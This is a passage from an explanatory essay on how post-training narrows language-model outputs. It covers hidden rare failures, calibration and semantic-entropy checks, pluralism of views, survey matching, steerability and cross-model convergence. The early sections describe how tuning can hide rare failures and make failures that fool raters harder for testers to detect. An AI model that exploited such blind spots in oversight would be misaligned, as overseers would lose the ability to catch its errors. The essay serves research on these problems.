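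Ordinary comparisons of training methods can't show whether narrowing helps oversight or hides rare failures. For example, *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) compared a small model before tuning, after SFT, after DPO and after both. Each version gave one answer of at most 50 tokens to each of 100 prompts, with random sampling turned off. Even a perfect score would leave room for failures on up to 3% of prompts, and the test doesn't measure the less likely answers to any prompt.

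Tuning can greatly lower a model's average failure rate without improving the worst cases. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time on 999 prompts and 50% of the time on one more. If tuning lowers the 1% to 0.01% and doesn't affect the last prompt, the average failure rate falls from 1.05% to 0.06%. A developer who reported only the average would show a 94% improvement, even though the model would still fail half the time on the last prompt.

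The formula for the RLHF optimum suggests that whether narrowing helps oversight or hides failures depends on the kind of failure. At β = 0.1, if the reward model scores a failure one point below a good answer, the failure's odds relative to that answer fall by a factor of about 22,000. If it scores the two equally, those odds don't change, and if it scores the failure higher, they rise. Preference tuning should therefore suppress failures much more strongly when raters recognise them than when raters are fooled. Failures that fool raters are also harder for testers to spot.

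Real training is less thorough than the formula implies. If an RLHF run samples a million answers, a one-in-a-million failure will appear once on average, so the reward can hardly reduce that failure directly. The failure becomes rarer only if the model generalises from more common ones. DPO can even make failures more likely. When Razin and colleagues used it to train a model on pairs of refusals, the model became less likely to refuse.

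Researchers could test directly whether narrowing hides rare failures with the released checkpoints of open models, such as Olmo 3's from before and after DPO. They could use importance sampling to estimate each checkpoint's probability of giving a harmful answer to the same prompts, then compare the highest probabilities as well as the averages. They would also need to adjust for the base or SFT model's incoherent answers, since a garbled reply to a harmful request is a different kind of failure.

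### When samples stop disagreeing

Some methods for catching errors depend on the variety that tuning removes. One of them, semantic entropy, uses disagreement between a model's answers as a sign that the answers are unreliable. It is calculated by sampling several answers to the same question, grouping answers that imply each other, and taking the entropy across the groups.

Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and ten samples give 1932 six times, 1934 three times and 1936 once. The entropy is 0.90 nats, which gives the user a reason to check. If a tuned model answers 1932 all ten times, the entropy is zero whether or not 1932 is right. Majority voting has the same problem, because repeated samples can't correct an error they all share.

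Small samples miss rare answers, so the check looks more reassuring than it should. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a survey of these methods, two common ways of calculating semantic entropy underestimate it, though a newer estimator corrects for this. Even after ten identical answers, the chance that the next one differs could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

#### Why base models are calibrated

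Disagreement among sampled answers is informative only if it tracks error. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, for example if it is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured confidence as the share of sampled answers with the most common meaning. They tested base and tuned models from several families, with up to 70 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. Base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Tuned models were not reliably well calibrated, nor were base models that reasoned step by step before answering.

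One explanation for the base models' calibration is the way pretraining works. Suppose a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on a group of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could predict its training text better by giving that answer less often. Pretraining should find such an easy improvement, provided the model can predict how likely it is to give each answer before it starts writing. Step-by-step reasoning breaks that condition, because the model often can't predict which answer its reasoning will reach.

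Preference tuning has no such pressure towards calibration. Suppose a base model gives one answer with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3, and these match their chances of being right. If a reward model has no other information and scores each answer by its chance of being right, the first scores 0.4 higher. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the first answer's odds by exp(4), or about 55, which raises its probability to 99%. Ten samples from this policy will nearly always agree, although the answer is still wrong 30% of the time.

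Yet a single answer from the tuned model is more likely to be right, at nearly 70% compared with 58% for the base model (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). This helps a user who reads one answer, but an overseer who samples ten no longer gets the warning. The answer "probably" in Casper and colleagues' example would help both, but only if training rewards the model for stating its uncertainty accurately.

#### How much of the signal survives

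OpenAI reported in 2023 that RLHF had harmed GPT-4's calibration on question answering, according to Casper and colleagues. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) found that an RLHF model looked badly calibrated, but that raising its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on several tasks. With two possible answers, that temperature turns a confidence of 92% into 73%. The tuned model had apparently become too confident generally, but had kept much of the information about which answers were doubtful.

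Adjusting the temperature never changes which of two answers the model favours, so it can't fix everything. It also works best when researchers can read the model's probabilities directly. Kadavath and colleagues called their test a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause problems that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

More recent evidence suggests that sampled answers lose more of the signal than the model's probabilities do. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, drew ten answers to each of 790 questions that invite common misconceptions. All ten answers fell into one group on 40% of the questions when compared by wording, and on 79% when compared by embeddings. The results held at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.5. In a separate comparison, the base version of Qwen3 14B gave a single group of answers on only 1% of questions.

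When all the sampled answers to a question fall into one group, sampling can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Liu measured this with AUROC, the chance that a method rates a random wrong answer as more uncertain than a random right one. Sampling's AUROC was 0.5, the same as guessing, because every such question gets the same uncertainty score. The entropy of the model's token probabilities did slightly better on these questions, at 0.60, and reached 0.72 on grade-school maths. Token entropy also takes less compute, since it needs only one answer, but 0.60 is too weak to rely on.

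Liu also measured token entropy at each stage of training. It fell from 1.18 nats in the base model to 1.06 after SFT and 0.78 after DPO, so about 70% of the drop happened during DPO. The model still had two-thirds of its original token entropy, but much of that was probably uncertainty about phrasing. The difference between the 40% and 79% figures also shows how much these checks depend on the rule for deciding when two answers mean the same thing.

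One proposed remedy is to train models so that agreement among their answers is again a sign that the answers are correct. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) samples a group of answers to each question, then combines a reward for correctness with one that encourages agreement on right answers and discourages it on wrong ones. A model trained this way could be narrow on questions it can answer and varied on questions it can't, which is the kind of variety an overseer needs. The method requires known correct answers during training, so it suits factual questions better than the open-ended requests for which developers mostly use preference tuning.

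## What narrowing does to differences of opinion, style and culture

When a question has one right answer, disagreement between samples is useful mainly as a warning. Other questions have several acceptable answers, and well-informed people differ over them. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) separates correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if someone can verify it conclusively or if nearly everyone accepts it. It is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Developers may rule out some answers for other reasons, such as safety. If more than one reasonable answer remains, variety is legitimate and worth preserving.

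### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues define three ways a model can represent differing views. A model has Overton pluralism if it presents all the reasonable views. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A model has steerable pluralism if it can answer from a particular perspective when asked to, and distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

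Suppose 60% of a city's residents want to ban cars from the centre and 40% don't. Three models that answer the question "Should the city ban cars from its centre?" could each pass a different test:

| Behaviour | Overton | Steerable | Distributional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always explains both sides, even when told to argue for one | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Says yes 60% of the time and no 40%, whatever the instructions | Fail | Fail | Pass |
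| Says yes unless told to argue for no | Fail | Pass | Fail |

Per-prompt diversity would be highest for the model that matches the residents, but a user who asked it once would read only one view.

The distributional test also depends on which population is chosen. A model that matches the views of one city may be far from those of the whole country. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore recommends that researchers state whose judgements define success and how a model should respond to disagreement.

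### Several views in one answer

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett found that tuning can reduce distributional pluralism while increasing Overton pluralism. They gave 434 controversial yes-or-no questions to the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and drew five answers to each. GPT-4 sorted the answers by the position they took. Most of the base model's answers said either yes or no, while the chat model's answers presented both sides much more often. The chat model's answers were also about eleven times as long and shared about twice as much vocabulary with each other.

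Lake and colleagues used 50 open-ended questions, mostly requests for information or advice, to test whether useful content had disappeared. GPT-4 rated how helpful each base model answer was and how much of it the chat model's answer covered. Base answers containing a lot that the chat answer left out were usually poor. The researchers conclude that most of the apparent loss of diversity comes from quality control and from combining information into single answers.

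This is a good reason not to treat similar answers as evidence of suppressed views, at least for questions that a long answer can cover. But five samples would usually miss a view that the base model expressed one time in a hundred, and an answer with a low overall rating can still contain a good idea. The explanation also works less well for creative requests, because one poem won't contain as much variety as five.

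Preference tuning doesn't always encourage balanced answers either. Sorensen and colleagues point out that people tend to prefer assertive answers, which could work against Overton pluralism. Developers who want several views in each answer can reward that directly, as *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) does with a small model.

### Matching a population's opinions

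Opinion surveys show how far a model's answers are from those of real people. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys to nine models. They compared the probabilities that each model gave to the options with the answers of Americans overall and of 60 demographic groups. For a question with N ordered options, the score is

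1 − W / (N − 1)

where W is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps along the scale by which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If everyone chose "a great deal" on a four-point scale and the model always chose the next option, W would be 1 and the score 0.67. If the model always chose the opposite end, the score would be zero.

Models tuned on human feedback generally matched the public's opinions less well than base models did, and their answers moved towards those of more liberal, educated and wealthy people. text-davinci-003 matched all five political groups less well than the base model davinci did. The match score fell from 0.772 to 0.661 for very conservative people and from 0.768 to 0.711 for very liberal ones. A change of political position alone should have brought the model closer to at least one group. Less varied answers would explain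 a drop for every group, and text-davinci-003 did concentrate its answers heavily, giving Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%. However, OpenAI changed more than the tuning between these two models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning.

Sorensen and colleagues got similar results with newer models. On a set of international survey questions, the distance between Llama 2 13B's answers and those of Americans rose from 0.37 in the base model to 0.53 in the tuned one, where zero means identical. For Gemma 7B, it rose from 0.36 to 0.52. Tuning brought a model closer to people in only one of their comparisons, which involved GPT-3 and a personality questionnaire.

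These studies don't separate preference tuning from SFT. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) separated them by comparing the Tülu 3 checkpoints on the World Values Survey in 12 countries. In each prompt, Ziaei described a real respondent in about 60 words and asked the model to predict that person's answer to a question. Ziaei then divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers, so a ratio of 1 means the predictions are as spread out as the real answers.

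| Version of Llama 3.1 70B | Spread relative to people | Distance from people's answers (W) | Answers predicted exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.22 | 0.52 | 50.3% |
| After SFT | 0.59 | 0.71 | 51.2% |
| After DPO | 0.64 | 0.69 | 49.7% |
| After verifiable rewards | 0.60 | 0.69 | 50.6% |
| DPO version, then tuned on survey answers | 0.50 | 0.55 | 57.9% |

SFT accounted for all of the narrowing here, and DPO slightly widened the spread. Some of the base model's extra spread was error, because its predictions were further from the right answer on average. But the overall distribution of its answers was still the closest to the real one.

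The last row shows why accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model represents a population. After further DPO training on survey answers, the model predicted individuals' answers better, but its answers had only half the spread of human answers. It kept 70% to 87% of the spread in Western, industrialised countries and 11% in Nigeria. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed only 3.7% of its predictions. A program that always gave the most common answer in each country would be right 63% of the time and have no spread.

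Part of this loss comes from the task, since anyone guessing a stranger's opinion from a short description does best by guessing a common one. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found that conventional statistical models also produced too little variance on such a task, and that language models' answers had a more realistic spread. Removing safety training had no consistent effect on the variance ratio, which rose from 0.85 to 0.90 for gpt-oss but fell from 0.67 to 0.45 for Gemma 3.

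The advantage of base models extends beyond opinion surveys. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared how well base models and their tuned versions predicted human behaviour. The base model did better in almost every pair, and the gap grew over successive generations of Qwen models.

### Steering a model to another view

A narrow default matters less if users can change it. When Santurkar and colleagues asked models to answer as members of particular groups, the answers usually moved closer to those groups' opinions, but only modestly.

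Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, tested how well models can be steered by examples. They gave models several answers from the same source, such as one person's replies to a survey, and asked for the next one. Across 76 comparisons between base models and their tuned versions, tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 and raised it in 7. On ordinary tests of ability, it significantly lowered accuracy in only 2 of 24. The tuned models could still infer the task from examples, but were worse at inferring whose answers they had to predict. The proposed remedy, spectrum tuning, trains a base model on many such collections of answers. On new tasks, the resulting model was usually as steerable as the base model and sometimes more so.

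In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer tracked how models lose steerability during training. Each question describes an everyday decision between two actions, which represent opposite sides of a cultural difference such as individualism and collectivism. A question might ask whether to take a job abroad or stay near ageing parents. They trained models to favour one side, then tested them on new questions, including some on topics left out of training. One test gave the model no principle to follow, while another told it to follow one side's principle, then the other's. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed both instructions.

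With SFT, the models' defaults collapsed onto the trained side early in the first pass through the data. Steerability started high and declined as training continued. RLHF and DPO had the same effects, and a weaker KL penalty made the models harder to steer. In multiple-choice tests, models that could no longer be steered picked the trained side whichever principle the prompt named. Steerability lasted longer when the models answered in their own words, and some could still argue for a view after they had stopped picking the matching option.

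Most of these failures don't look like refusals. When steering failed, the model usually also failed a simpler test, in which it only had to identify the action that matched the stated principle. Dierking and colleagues then fine-tuned the collapsed Llama 3.1 models on that simpler task. Both recognition and steerability rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions, while the default mostly stayed the same. The two tasks use similar prompts, so some of the recovery may have come from practice with the format. But a developer can apparently restore steerability without giving up the chosen default.

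The experiment pushed models in one direction much more consistently than ordinary training does, so we can't use it to estimate how much steerability commercial models have lost. Real training data contain a mix of views. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that post-training amplifies imbalances in such a mix, as the RLHF formula predicts.

Dierking and colleagues also propose an objective that lets developers choose how often each view appears. It adds a penalty, with weight λ, for departing from a target mix q. At the optimum, the share of view s is

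p(s) ∝ p_RLHF(s)^(1−a) × q(s)^a, where a = λ/(β + λ)

and p_RLHF(s) is the view's share under ordinary RLHF. In the example of the car ban, a 60% majority among raters becomes 98% of the model's answers at β = 0.1. If the developer sets a 60:40 target, the majority's share falls to 90% at λ = 0.1 and 68% at λ = 0.9. The penalty changes only how often each view appears, leaving the relative probabilities of answers that express the same view unchanged. In a preliminary test on an 8-billion-parameter model, a version of this method moved the mix of views closer to its target while still training the model to favour one side of a different cultural difference.

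### The Artificial Hivemind

Asking several models gives a user more variety only if the models differ from each other. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested this with Infinity-Chat, a collection of about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot. They chose 100 of these requests, collected 50 answers to each from every model they tested, and reported 25 models in detail.

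Answers from the same model were very similar. The average similarity between their embeddings exceeded 0.8 in 79% of the combinations of model and request. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case, and two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

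Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these similarity scores are hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues' reference range of 0.1 to 0.2 comes from randomly paired answers, almost all to unrelated requests. Two answers to the same request will share a topic and much of their vocabulary even if their ideas differ. Among pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after this correction.

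Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the study's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters of answers, one around a river and a smaller one around a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the metaphors in answers from 43 of the original models and found a river in 90% of them and weaving in only 3%. They found no substantial second cluster, so the answers were more concentrated than the original description suggests. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested on newer models.

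Neither study compared the models with people, who may also compare time to a river. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, did so for other tasks. They collected human responses to two creativity tests and passages of *Harry Potter* fan fiction, and counted a human response as covered if at least one model output was close to it in meaning. Five tuned models each covered between 35% and 47% of the human responses on average, depending on the task. A same-sized sample of other people's responses covered about 89%. At a temperature of 1, the models' coverage rose to between 50% and 55%.

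The models were worst at covering unusual responses. In the fan fiction, the passages they missed were more likely to have characters from outside the *Harry Potter* world or to be written in fragments. Adding outputs from more models improved coverage less and less. This is good evidence that a few tuned models can't replace the variety of a crowd, but Yang, Wenger and So didn't test base models, so it doesn't show how much tuning contributed to the gap.

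#### Reward models and disagreement

Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 human ratings for each of several hundred answers and pairs of answers. Reward models' scores agreed less with people's average ratings when the answers were similar in quality or when raters disagreed about them. Training on such scores would amplify differences that people don't care about.

Some of this drop in agreement is a statistical effect. Correlations usually fall when researchers keep only answers of similar quality, because the real differences between them are smaller. Average ratings are also noisier when raters disagree. The results therefore show that reward models are unreliable at judging small differences, but not that they judge contested answers worse than their ordinary errors would predict.

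#### Where the similarity comes from

Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and training on other models' outputs as possible reasons why different models are alike, but they don't claim to know the cause. Training on other models' outputs could spread opinions as well as phrases, since *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* found that value preferences can pass from a teacher model to a student trained on its outputs.

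In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) trace part of the similarity to pretraining. They fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none about the test topics. The model still developed a favourite comparison for four of the five topics. Adding a single example could make an already common comparison much more common, but adding one that compared time to a sandwich, or hope to ice cream, had no such effect.

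They also gave base models a prompt that began "Sure! Happy to help." The Llama model compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, and Olmo 3 7B compared it to a thief in 85%. A plainer prompt produced more varied answers. These two models and Qwen3 8B most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. Evidently, models can tend toward the same metaphors before any tuning.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT reveals and amplifies convergence but doesn't introduce it. That is a little too strong, because five to seven copies of an unusual metaphor about time were enough to make the model adopt it. Real SFT datasets are also far larger and can repeat a pattern thousands of times. Pretraining data may also contain text by earlier chatbots, so some of a new base model's preferences could come from the tuning of older models.

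### Effects on people's writing

If people adopt a model's suggestions, its narrowness can carry over into their own work. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) provides the most direct evidence that tuning contributes to this effect. Participants wrote argumentative essays either alone, with help from the base model GPT-3, or with help from the tuned model InstructGPT. The average overlap between the key points of different essays was 0.154 for people writing alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the InstructGPT group's essays were significantly more alike than those written alone.

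Both models contributed similar amounts of text, so one group relying more on its model doesn't fully explain the difference. But the increase over writing alone was only about 8%, and the experiment can't separate the effect of preference tuning from that of supervised fine-tuning.

Later experiments found the same pattern in other kinds of writing, though without comparing tuned models with base models. Yang, Wenger and So report that Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that people's stories were rated more creative when they had AI assistance, but were also more alike. Anderson and colleagues (2024) found that people who used ChatGPT came up with more similar ideas. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) adds that these people felt more productive, so individual users may have no reason to notice the loss of variety.

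In a preregistered experiment on metaphors, *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) found that collective variety fell mainly where AI supplied the ideas. Groups of people with different language backgrounds still produced more varied metaphors with AI help, as long as they came up with the ideas themselves. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that most of this research puts a person in charge and uses AI as an assistant. The results may not apply when AI does most of the work and a person contributes at only one stage.

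### When a narrow default is right

A model need not reproduce every human disagreement. If it matched the public on a question of fact, it would repeat common misconceptions as often as people do. Santurkar and colleagues similarly warn against treating their survey scores as a target, since matching some groups more closely could mean repeating racist views. Overton pluralism can also give a fringe claim the same standing as a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, but note that models are not yet good at this.

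*SimBench* (2025) measured how well models reproduced the distribution of people's answers. Instruction tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew and disappeared at about 80% of the maximum possible entropy, which is roughly a 76:24 split on a yes-or-no question. Base models did better when people disagreed more than that.

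Even on questions of taste, a narrow default can be a sensible starting point. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that recommends recipes with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan. This works if the model can still be steered and the user knows what to ask for. Someone who wants a metaphor about time probably won't think to ask for one without rivers, so most people get the default.
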